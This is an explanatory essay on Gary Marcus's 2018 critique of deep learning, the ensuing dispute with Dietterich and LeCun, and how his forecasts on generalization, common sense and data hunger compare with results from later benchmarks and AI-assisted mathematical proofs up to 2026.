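# Gary Marcus's 2018 defense of skepticism about deep learning, and how its forecasts have held up

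## What did Marcus and his critics disagree about in January 2018?

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of the idea that neural networks alone can produce human-like machine intelligence. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, dated January 2, 2018, describes ten problems with deep learning, which was then and still is the leading technique in artificial intelligence (AI). Marcus concluded that researchers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines that can solve unfamiliar problems with human-like flexibility.

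The paper set off a dispute on Twitter within three days. The critics included Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook. Marcus replied later in January with an essay on the publishing site Medium, "In defense of skepticism about deep learning". This account draws on the paper and on reports of the exchange.

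### Deep learning and symbol manipulation

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce error on data. A network has input units that represent things like pixels or words, several layers of hidden units, and output units that represent the possible answers. To train a network to read handwritten digits, a programmer gives it labeled images, such as an image of a 2 with the label "2". The network computes an answer for each image. Back-propagation then calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and gradient descent changes every connection slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network gives the right digit for most images, including images that were not in the training data. Success on new inputs is called *generalization*.

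The digit example is *supervised* learning, because people supplied the labels. *Unsupervised* learning uses no labels. In one form, now usually called *self-supervised* learning, the network learns to predict a hidden part of the data, such as the next frame of a film or the next word of a sentence. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are neural networks trained this way on very large amounts of text, usually with further training afterwards. They had almost no part in the 2018 dispute.

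Symbol manipulation means computing with explicit variables and rules that apply to any value, as algebra and computer programs do. Marcus explained the idea at the end of that year in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). In the equation x = y + 2, giving y a value, such as 5, is *binding*, and adding 2 to that value is an *operation*. The rule gives 7 even if nobody has tried 5 before, and it works equally well for 5 million. Logical rules are general in the same way. From "plonk implies queegle" and "not queegle", we can infer "not plonk" without knowing what either word means.

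Much of early AI consisted of such rules, and researchers often call it GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". Marcus admitted in the paper that its systems tended to be brittle. They also needed a source for their rules. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he conceded that operations over variables, by themselves, explain nothing about learning. He gave this as the basic reason for wanting *hybrid* or *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with symbol manipulation. Researchers disagree about how much the two must be combined, and where.

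Marcus took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and his early work dealt with why children say "breaked" and "goed". In a 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the human mind depends on operations over variables, and he sorted neural network models into two classes. "Implementational" models build the machinery of symbols out of neuron-like units, while "eliminative" models try to do without it. He objected to the eliminative kind. He was also familiar with deep learning, which was used at Geometric Intelligence, the machine-learning company that he founded and Uber bought in 2016.

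### The state of the field at the start of 2018

Deep learning was then five years into a boom. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million adjustable parameters on about a million labeled pictures in roughly a thousand categories. It got the best results yet on the ImageNet test of object recognition. Advances in speech recognition, translation and the board game Go followed. Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". Marcus used that sentence as his main example of hype. He feared that broken promises would lead to a collapse of funding, a new "AI winter", and he feared even more that the field would concentrate on one convenient class of models and neglect riskier ideas.

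Others shared some of Marcus's doubts. In December 2017 François Chollet, the Google engineer behind the Keras software library, wrote that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. Hinton himself had told an interviewer that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, had agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that research in the field was no longer advancing quickly. A blog post of March 2018, *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*, discussed Marcus's paper alongside three other skeptical works of the time, on causality, language and learning by trial and error. Its author thought several of the objections were far from being solved, but still felt fairly confident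 that the next breakthroughs would come from some variety of neural network. So one could accept most of Marcus's complaints and still reject his conclusion. People disagreed about whether more work on neural networks would fix the faults.

### The ten concerns

Marcus described deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. His concerns, in his order, were these:

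1. It is data hungry. It works best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples, and it has no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, as a person can.
2. It is shallow and transfers poorly. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when testers moved the paddle to a different height.
3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside another clause.
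4. It struggles with open-ended inference, meaning conclusions that go beyond what a text states.
5. It is not transparent enough. Nobody can easily read off from millions of parameters why a network gave a certain answer.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge. A network that learned to predict how towers of blocks fall had to pick up its physics from pixels, without Newton's laws.
7. It cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation. Taller children know more words, but growing taller does not teach them any.
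8. It presumes a largely stable world. The rules of Go never change; politics and economies do.
9. Its answers are often untrustworthy. One network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle.
10. It is difficult to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee that a system that works in one set of circumstances will work in another.

Marcus traced many of these to one cause. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy even numbers, and they failed on odd ones. This led him to the idea of a *training space*, the region of possible inputs that the training examples cover. He argued that networks can fill in answers between known examples inside that region but break down outside it. Symbolic rules don't have this limit, because a variable can take any value. He wrote that the lack of a general solution to this problem was the main reason to look for "different kinds of solutions".

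The paper is more cautious than its reputation. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", and the other, on the stable world, contains "may be problematic". Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", but he conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any other technique. He saw no need to abandon deep learning and wanted to keep it as "one tool among many". The Next Web (2018) nevertheless reported that he thought the community should abandon it and start over. The misreading is partly understandable, because the same article reproduces a September 2017 tweet in which Marcus wrote that "we need to start over".

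Still, the hedges do not cover Marcus's conclusion about what AGI will require, which is a claim about the future. "Thus far" describes the systems of 2017, and no later system can make that description false. To get from the description to the conclusion, Marcus argued that if the faults all come from how networks generalize beyond their training space, more data and bigger networks will only push the faults further out. His evidence was that the same kind of failure had appeared in the small networks of 1997 and the much larger ones of 2017. That is a fair reason for suspicion but well short of proof. He later acknowledged this in Nautilus, where he granted Dietterich that nobody had delivered formal proofs about the limits of deep learning.

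### The objections and the answers

In his first tweet, on January 4, Dietterich called the paper disappointing. He wrote that Marcus "barely addresses the accomplishments of deep learning", such as translation, and minimizes others. Dietterich was right about translation. Marcus mentions it in a list of successes at the beginning and again among the "major advances" at the end, but does not discuss how a network does it. The omission matters because translation was a difficult case for his argument. He had argued that language understanding cannot be a matter of sorting inputs into a fixed set of categories, since the possible sentences and meanings are endless, and that deep learning was therefore unsuited to it. Yet a translation network accepts sentences that nobody has written before and produces new ones in another language. One could reply that translating a sentence requires less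 than understanding it, but Marcus did not argue this in the paper.

Dietterich's complaint about ImageNet was weaker. Marcus had called it a "very finite world", and Dietterich asked whether a thousand categories was really so few. The number hardly matters, because ImageNet comes with a closed list of answers, which most questions in life lack.

Dietterich also objected that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". Synced quotes him as saying that a translation network reads the source sentence, represents it in memory and then generates the output, and that it does so better than anything GOFAI ever produced. Marcus had acknowledged that networks form internal representations, such as units that respond to horizontal lines, but he held that these amount to flat lists of features, with no explicit variables and nothing that directly marks one clause as part of another.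 That answers Dietterich's tweet as worded, but it leaves open the harder question of whether a network with no built-in structure can acquire something equivalent through training. The experiments Marcus cited showed that the networks of 2017 mostly had not.

Dietterich also described deep learning as "essentially a new style of programming", called differentiable programming. A programmer builds a system from reusable parts, such as convolutions (which let a network recognize an object anywhere in a picture) and memory units. Each part's output changes smoothly with its parameters, so gradient descent can train the whole system at once. On this view, a list of what current networks cannot do is like a list of what nobody has programmed yet. Marcus was surprisingly receptive to this idea. He had already praised neural networks with an external memory, and similar experiments, as "tentative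 steps" toward joining networks with symbols. In December 2018 he wrote in Nautilus that differentiable programming was incorporating symbol manipulation, with operations like those of a microprocessor.

That reply answers the objection but makes the dispute harder to settle. If a neural network with the right sort of memory unit already counts as partly symbolic, then Marcus and Dietterich could each cite the same successful machine as evidence for his own view. Marcus's older distinction between implementational and eliminative models makes his position consistent, but it doesn't provide a test that an outsider could apply to a given system.

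LeCun endorsed Dietterich's tweets, writing "Tom is exactly right". Marcus (2022) recalled in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* that LeCun also dismissed the paper as "mostly wrong". (By 2022, LeCun's own public statements had come close to the paper's thesis.) LeCun's specific charge was that Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning. Taken literally, the charge is false. In a section on unsupervised learning, Marcus writes that deep learning and unsupervised learning are "not in logical opposition", and he describes LeCun's own proposal to train a network on video by having it predict each frame from the one before. Marcus considers such methods useful, but he argues that they still produce data-hungry systems without explicit variables and sees no advance toward open-ended inference.

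LeCun's charge is stronger as a complaint about emphasis. Marcus judges unsupervised learning in a few lines and cites no experiment. Nearly all his evidence for the ten concerns comes from networks trained on labeled examples or game scores. In a footnote, he also excludes several other uses of deep learning from the paper's scope, including generative models and the learning of probability distributions. Language models fit both descriptions, since they learn a probability distribution over text and generate new text from it. Marcus thus left the branch of the field that was about to matter most out of his survey, while judging the training method behind it in advance. In an interview for Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, after he had co-founded a robotics company, he again introduced deep learning by saying, "The basic idea is supervised learning".

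LeCun also said that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had ever made was "exactly zero", as Synced reported. The paper makes four: a kind of unsupervised learning in which machines set their own goals, as children do; hybrids with symbolic systems; borrowing from cognitive and developmental psychology; and harder tests, such as answering open questions about an arbitrary video or assembling IKEA shelves from the instructions. These may be valuable as directions for research, but LeCun's remark, though rude, was partly right, because none of them comes with a design that an engineer could build. A year later the interviewer for Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019) asked Marcus for examples of the kind of hybrid he favored, and he answered, "I don't think that what I want exists in AI yet."

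The hostile tone was new, since Marcus and LeCun had debated on good terms at NYU in October 2017. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls that he opened that debate with a list of points on which they agreed, which LeCun had accepted beforehand, and he dates the break to the day the paper appeared. Several lines that people now quote from the feud came later. In November 2018 LeCun said, by Marcus's account, that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticize it because he did not develop algorithms. That exchange began when Marcus tweeted an interview with Bengio, and The Next Web covered it at the time in *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018). Marcus's *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* shows that LeCun's remark about Marcus fighting a "rearguard action" comes from a quarrel about language models in 2019 and 2020.

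### Four forecasts

The paper's predictions lie scattered among its descriptions of the systems of the day. In a form that one can check against later evidence, they come to this:

1. Neural networks alone will not generalize reliably outside their training space.
2. Common sense and open-ended inference will remain beyond neural networks alone, and self-supervised prediction will not change that.
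3. Neural networks will stay data hungry, needing far more examples than people do.
4. AGI will need symbolic components.

Marcus's forecast about generalization matters most, because he derived many of the other problems from it. It is also the easiest to misjudge. If a company trains a network on more data and it then answers a question that was once difficult, the network may have learned to generalize beyond its training data, or the new data may just cover questions like that one. A fair test needs inputs that are demonstrably unlike the training data.

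Marcus was least guarded about common sense. He wrote that deep learning "has little to offer such problems" and that entirely different sorts of tools were needed alongside it. He gave examples of questions that people answer at once, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to solve such problems with deep learning. The addition about self-supervised prediction comes from his assessment of LeCun's video proposal, and it extends the forecast to the method that later produced large language models. The forecast about data is based on the same assessment, in which Marcus expected the systems to keep needing large amounts of data even after people stopped labeling the examples.

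The forecast about AGI is somewhat stronger than the paper's text. Marcus wrote there only that "other techniques" must supplement deep learning, and that integrating it with symbolic systems "may be" the right move. He was firmer by December 2018, when his best guess in Nautilus was that some parts of any generally intelligent system, though not all, would map perfectly onto the primitives of symbol manipulation. He did not settle whether those parts must be inside the network or whether ordinary software the network calls would be enough.

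None of the four has a date or a numerical threshold. Marcus did not say what error rate would count as reliable, or how many examples a system could use before it counted as data-hungry. Without a date, a forecast that something will not happen can be proven wrong at any time but never conclusively confirmed, and the one about AGI cannot be fully tested until someone builds a machine that both sides would call generally intelligent.

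## Can neural networks now generalize and reason beyond their training examples?

Marcus's forecast about generalization grew out of his 1997 experiment with even numbers. He trained three-layer networks to reproduce numbers written in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, so that 12 (1100 in binary) gave 12. After training on even numbers alone, the networks could also reproduce some even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14. But they failed on odd numbers. For example, a network given 15 answered 14.

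In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, so the network copied three digits correctly and got the last one wrong. Every even number ends in 0, so the last input unit was never active during training. Back-propagation changes a connection in proportion to the error at its far end multiplied by the activity at its near end. That activity was always zero for the connections leading out of the last input unit, so they kept their random initial strengths. The last output unit was always trained to stay off, so nothing taught the network to pass a 1 through that position. Marcus reports that adding hidden units or further layers did not help.

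The network arguably made no mistake, because two rules fit the even numbers equally well: "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there". People prefer the first rule, which is more general. The experiment shows that networks of this design learn each digit separately. An engineer can change that by making all positions share the same connections, as convolution does for images. Marcus accepted this, but replied that the fix works for only one class of problems. That left open whether varied training could give a network a broad preference for general rules without an engineer building it in.

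### New combinations of familiar parts

Marcus's paper cited two language experiments from 2017 as evidence that the problem persisted. In one, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested networks that answered questions by picking out words in a passage. One network correctly named John Elway as the quarterback in a question about a Super Bowl. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence to the passage about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl". Such additions cut the mean accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%.

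Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they chose the test commands at random, the networks got nearly all of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in all sorts of combinations. As in the even-number problem, the networks failed to generalize, and the best one got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

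Six years later the same two researchers overturned much of their own result. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in Nature in 2023, they used a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 1.4 million parameters. They changed how it was trained rather than adding symbolic parts. It trained on a long series of short episodes, each with its own invented vocabulary and grammar. In each episode it received a few worked examples and had to carry out new instructions using the same words. Memorizing the meanings didn't help because they changed between episodes.

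Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a test of the same type. Some nonsense words, such as "dax", stood for colored circles, and others stood for operations such as "repeat three times". People produced the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. With similar training, a network also made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" combinations that earlier networks had failed on. But it failed completely when the right answer was longer than any answer in training.

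An ordinary network can therefore learn to treat a word as something like a variable, which counts against the strong version of Marcus's forecast. The failure on length supports his view, since the network could handle only the kind of novelty it was trained on.

### Altered problems and longer puzzles

Large language models have been trained on far more kinds of problems than earlier networks, but in 2024 and 2025 researchers could still lower their accuracy with small changes. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that some of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, although the strongest model they tested lost much less. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, in *MATH-Perturb* (2025), rewrote 279 difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked.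 OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points and a Google reasoning model about 13. Some of the models were apparently still applying the original method. Even so, they solved most of the altered problems, none of which the networks of 2017 could have attempted.

The most disputed study of this kind was Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. It tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models did well on medium-sized puzzles, but by about ten disks their accuracy had dropped to zero.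 As they approached that point they wrote less working, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen answered with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the AI model Claude. He later said that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but two of its objections were serious. First, a model that has to print every move can run out of permitted output, and models did much better when asked for a program that generates the moves. Second, Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat for three have no solution, but Apple still counted it as a failure when models didn't solve them.

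Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. Apple's river-crossing result therefore came largely from bad design, but its Hanoi result partly held up.

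The surviving part is weaker evidence for Marcus than it looks, because accuracy would fall steeply on long puzzles whether a solver had never learned the rule or was just careless. A solver that has learned the rule perfectly but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand has a 0.999ⁿ chance of finishing *n* moves without error, which is 77% for eight disks (255 moves) and 36% for ten. However, such mistakes alone don't explain why the models wrote less working on the hardest puzzles.

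ARC-AGI, a series of tests designed by François Chollet, largely avoids the problem of length. Each task in the early versions shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The final test tasks are secret. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the 2019 version in December 2024, using a great deal of computing power. In March 2025, Chollet's group released a harder version, on which models then scored in single digits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it in February 2026.

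The third version appeared in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Experience with the previous version suggests that such scores go out of date within a year.

These results partly support both sides. Every secret task has its own rule, so a model that solves most of them has found rules that nobody showed it. But scores fell back to nearly zero when the format changed, as Marcus would expect if companies had trained their models on many similar puzzles. The models seem to generalize well within a familiar format and much less well to a new one.

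### Common sense and the four challenges

The forecast about common sense has fared worse. Today's chatbots correctly answer that a polyester shirt won't make a salad and that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot. These two answers are weak evidence, because Marcus published the questions and the answers may be in the training data. A better test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. By 2019, language models with some additional training got more than 90% of such questions right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a paper Marcus co-wrote, acknowledges this. It accepts that the test can no longer show that machines lack common sense, though it does not conclude that they have acquired it.

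Marcus also proposed four larger challenges in 2018, and progress on them has been very uneven:

- **Science.** He suggested the Allen Institute's eighth-grade science test. The institute's own program, Aristo, which relied heavily on language models, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in 2019. AI has since gone far beyond school science.
- **Comprehension.** Current models routinely answer open questions about a video or a text, including questions about motives and consequences. How often they invent details is the remaining problem.
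- **Game playing.** Learning one game should help with another. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its agent SIMA, trained on all but one of a set of 3D games, did nearly as well on the missing game as an agent trained on that game. This is the transfer Marcus asked for, though SIMA played well below human level.
- **Robotic assembly.** In 2025 the Manual2Skill project had a vision-language model read IKEA manuals and direct a robot arm, which assembled several simple pieces. No robot does this dependably in an ordinary home. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes, puts deployed humanoid robots at far less than 1% of human productivity.

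The science result especially counts against the forecast. Marcus chose that challenge because some of its questions "require inference beyond what is explicitly stated", and a system built largely on self-supervised prediction passed it within two years.

### Research mathematics and physics

In 2026 the best results moved from examinations to research. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave the same model 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 final answers right, including several that were counted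 as wrong until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof without a conventional paper, as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Lean community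 expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement reproduced in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Alpöge did much of the work himself. By his own account, summarized by MoveTheNeedle.news, he started with a simpler setting and then steered the search toward another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof cannot have been in the training data, because nobody had one. It is hard to describe this as anything but open-ended inference, which the second forecast said neural networks alone would not achieve. Whether they achieved it alone is debatable, since a person and a proof checker both took part.

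The models still make mistakes in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers without Lean code, less than 1% of them, have since been retracted over a sign error. That would be a respectable record for human authors, though undiscovered errors may remain. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests of its own before anyone relies on it.

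Results in mathematics may also overstate the models' general ability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A developer can automatically check millions of practice answers in mathematics or programming and reward the correct ones, but can't do that for a biography or a legal strategy. If this explains the gap, the models are strongest where companies can most easily enlarge the training space, which is roughly what Marcus's theory would predict.

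### The Marcus–Brundage challenges

Marcus has his own list of tasks, many of them open-ended. On December 30, 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they named ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide. Each task must take only modest resources, something like a million dollars of computing plus ten person-weeks of work, and ten entirely separate systems would not count.

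On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The table compares the list with results up to December 2026. The judgments are provisional because the panel makes the final decision.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists, without inventing anything | Undecided; the ban on invention is the difficult part |
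| Answer questions about new novels in the same way | Undecided, for the same reason |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without hallucinations | Undecided |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Doubtful; leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI's games in March 2026 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Plausible for a single brief; the bet sets no number |
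| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partly shown; Lean proofs are far longer, but most software has no comparable check |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement | The Riemann proof has the caliber, but Alpöge guided the work |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Shown in substance; the bet specifies a test on 20 papers |

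Marcus's count went out of date two days after he published it, when Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year, £1 million grant for a project on the same theorem. In a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that he compiled the code and ran a separate checking tool, which it passed. He adds that the proof follows the early literature and teaches mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem. This does not affect the bet, because the bet requires only the conversion of existing proofs.

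Larger conversions followed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to convert the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over more than 500 articles. The work took 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, so the agents could not simply transcribe what they read. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that on November 4 the company released a Lean version of a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

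The bet's formal test requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and these projects, though large, cover only a few areas. Their cost is also unclear, and Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his whole grant. Still, with 500 articles converted, scoring this task as zero would be perverse. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who specialize in such conversions, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026).

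Marcus could be wrong about whether neural networks can generalize and still win his bet with Miles Brundage. If AI fails only the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, it will have completed seven tasks and Brundage will have to pay. An early set of 54 forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%. But few people could do those three tasks either, so failing them would be weak evidence about whether neural networks can generalize.

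### Outside the training space, or a larger training space?

Marcus could accept every success described here and reply that the training space has grown. The models were trained on most of published mathematics, and each step in a new proof resembles a known one. On this view, the Riemann proof is a long series of interpolations.

The reply depends on where the training space ends. In the 1997 experiment the boundary was exact, because one digit had never varied, but nobody can draw such a boundary around the training data of a large language model. If the space includes everything reachable by combining familiar steps, it includes most of what human mathematicians do, and the forecast no longer rules out anything important. If it includes only close variants of the training examples, the 2026 results are outside it, and the forecast that networks cannot reliably generalize beyond it is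 hard to defend, at least in mathematics.

A fair test would repeat the even-number experiment at modern scale. Researchers would remove a specific grammatical construction or branch of algebra, for example, from the training data, train the model, and then explain the missing material in the prompt. They would test the model on problems increasingly distant from anything in the data, keeping the number of steps the same so that ordinary slips do not distort the result. Accuracy should fall with distance if the model is interpolating, but stay about level if it has learned to apply rules to any value.

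Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues did something close to this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small language models from scratch on artificial letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. Accuracy was perfect on familiar combinations of operations and collapsed on new ones. That supports Marcus, but only for small models trained on narrow data, which are the most likely to fail. Lake and Baroni's network was also small, but it succeeded on new combinations because its training was varied. Settling the matter would require testing a model as large as those that prove theorems, trained on data that outsiders can inspect, but the companies that build such models do not publish their training data.

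## Do neural networks still need far more data than people?

To explain why he called deep learning data hungry, Marcus made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition once can work out whether they or their best friend has a schmister, and that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus argued that people can do this because they represent relationships between variables, and that deep learning had no mechanism for it.

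He also cited an experiment he and three colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to short strings of syllables with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard strings of entirely new syllables and paid more attention to those that broke the pattern. The ImageNet network of 2012, by contrast, learned from about a million labeled pictures, and its makers showed it each picture many times in shifted and mirrored versions.

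The comparison is uneven because the infants had already heard seven months of speech, while the network started with random connection strengths. The two minutes cover only the time the infants took to learn one new pattern, while the million pictures were used to train the network from scratch. The forecast that neural networks will stay data hungry combines two questions, which are how much data a trained model needs to learn something new and how much it takes to produce that model. Since 2018, the evidence on these two questions has gone in opposite directions.

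### Learning a new word from a prompt

Current language models handle "schmister" through *in-context learning*, which means using definitions or examples in the prompt without any change to the connection strengths. Suppose a user types in the definition, adds that Ana has a sister of 15 and a brother of 12, and asks whether Ana has a schmister. Somewhat simplified, the model then does the following:

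1. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. "Schmister" probably becomes several pieces with no useful meaning yet.
2. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text take in information from earlier positions. The numbers for "schmister" in the question can therefore absorb "sister", "over 10" and "under 21" from the definition.
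3. Later layers combine this with the facts about Ana. Her sister fits the definition and her brother doesn't.
4. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and "yes" should come out highest. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

Because the connection strengths stay the same, the model can use the new word only while the definition is in the prompt, whereas a person might remember it for years.

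OpenAI's GPT-3 could do something like this in 2020, less than two and a half years after Marcus's paper. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers showed it one finished example, then defined five more invented words and asked for a sentence using each. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote that some people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out for ice cream. All five sentences were at least plausible. Five sentences are little evidence, and using a word in a sentence is easier than working out who has a schmister. Still, GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word, and nobody had built a mechanism for definitions into it.

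### Learning a new language from a prompt

Working out the rules of a whole language is a harder test. Secondary-school students do this at the International Linguistics Olympiad, using a small set of examples from languages they have probably never seen. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the five individual problems from the 2026 contest before they were public. Members of the official jury graded the best answers as they would grade a student's. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, enough for a gold medal and fourth place.

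Claude's best result came on a problem about kinship terms in Sakurabiat, an Indigenous language of Brazil. This reverses the schmister example, because the model had to work out the words' meanings from a family tree. Prior knowledge of the languages doesn't seem to explain the score. When the researchers removed the languages' names and background information, Claude's score on an automatic version of the test fell by 3 points, within the margin of error.

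The jury also found that models sometimes explained the same feature of a language differently from one question to the next, and that they missed broad patterns some students found. In Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, no model isolated the element "-a-", which appears in sentences about the more distant past. Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have difficulty generalizing from sparse data. Even the winner of a parallel competition for models that fit on one modest graphics card got only 5.9 points, which would have put it in the bottom 5% of students.

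*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from 21 constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. Scores were low overall, but adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped. One small model gained 9.8 points on a 100-point scale for languages with vocabularies invented from scratch and 5.1 points for languages that borrow their words from natural ones. A larger gain for invented words would be expected if the model were using the entries, since it could partly guess the borrowed words without them.

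Models have done much worse when they had to learn from long documents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, invented a language called Camlang, with a grammar book and a dictionary, and translated some common-sense questions into it. GPT-5 got 98% of the questions right in English but only 47% in Camlang. A human participant with the same two books got 87%. Most of the models' correct answers came from matching individual words rather than applying the grammar. These results are preliminary, and one participant's score is weak evidence about people in general.

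For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 sets of material containing knowledge that models could not have picked up in training, such as the complete legal system of an imaginary country. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks based on this material, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, the success rate was below 1%, so the models had learned something from it. They often failed because they ignored information in the material. They did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to find a law in experimental data or simulate a complex environment.

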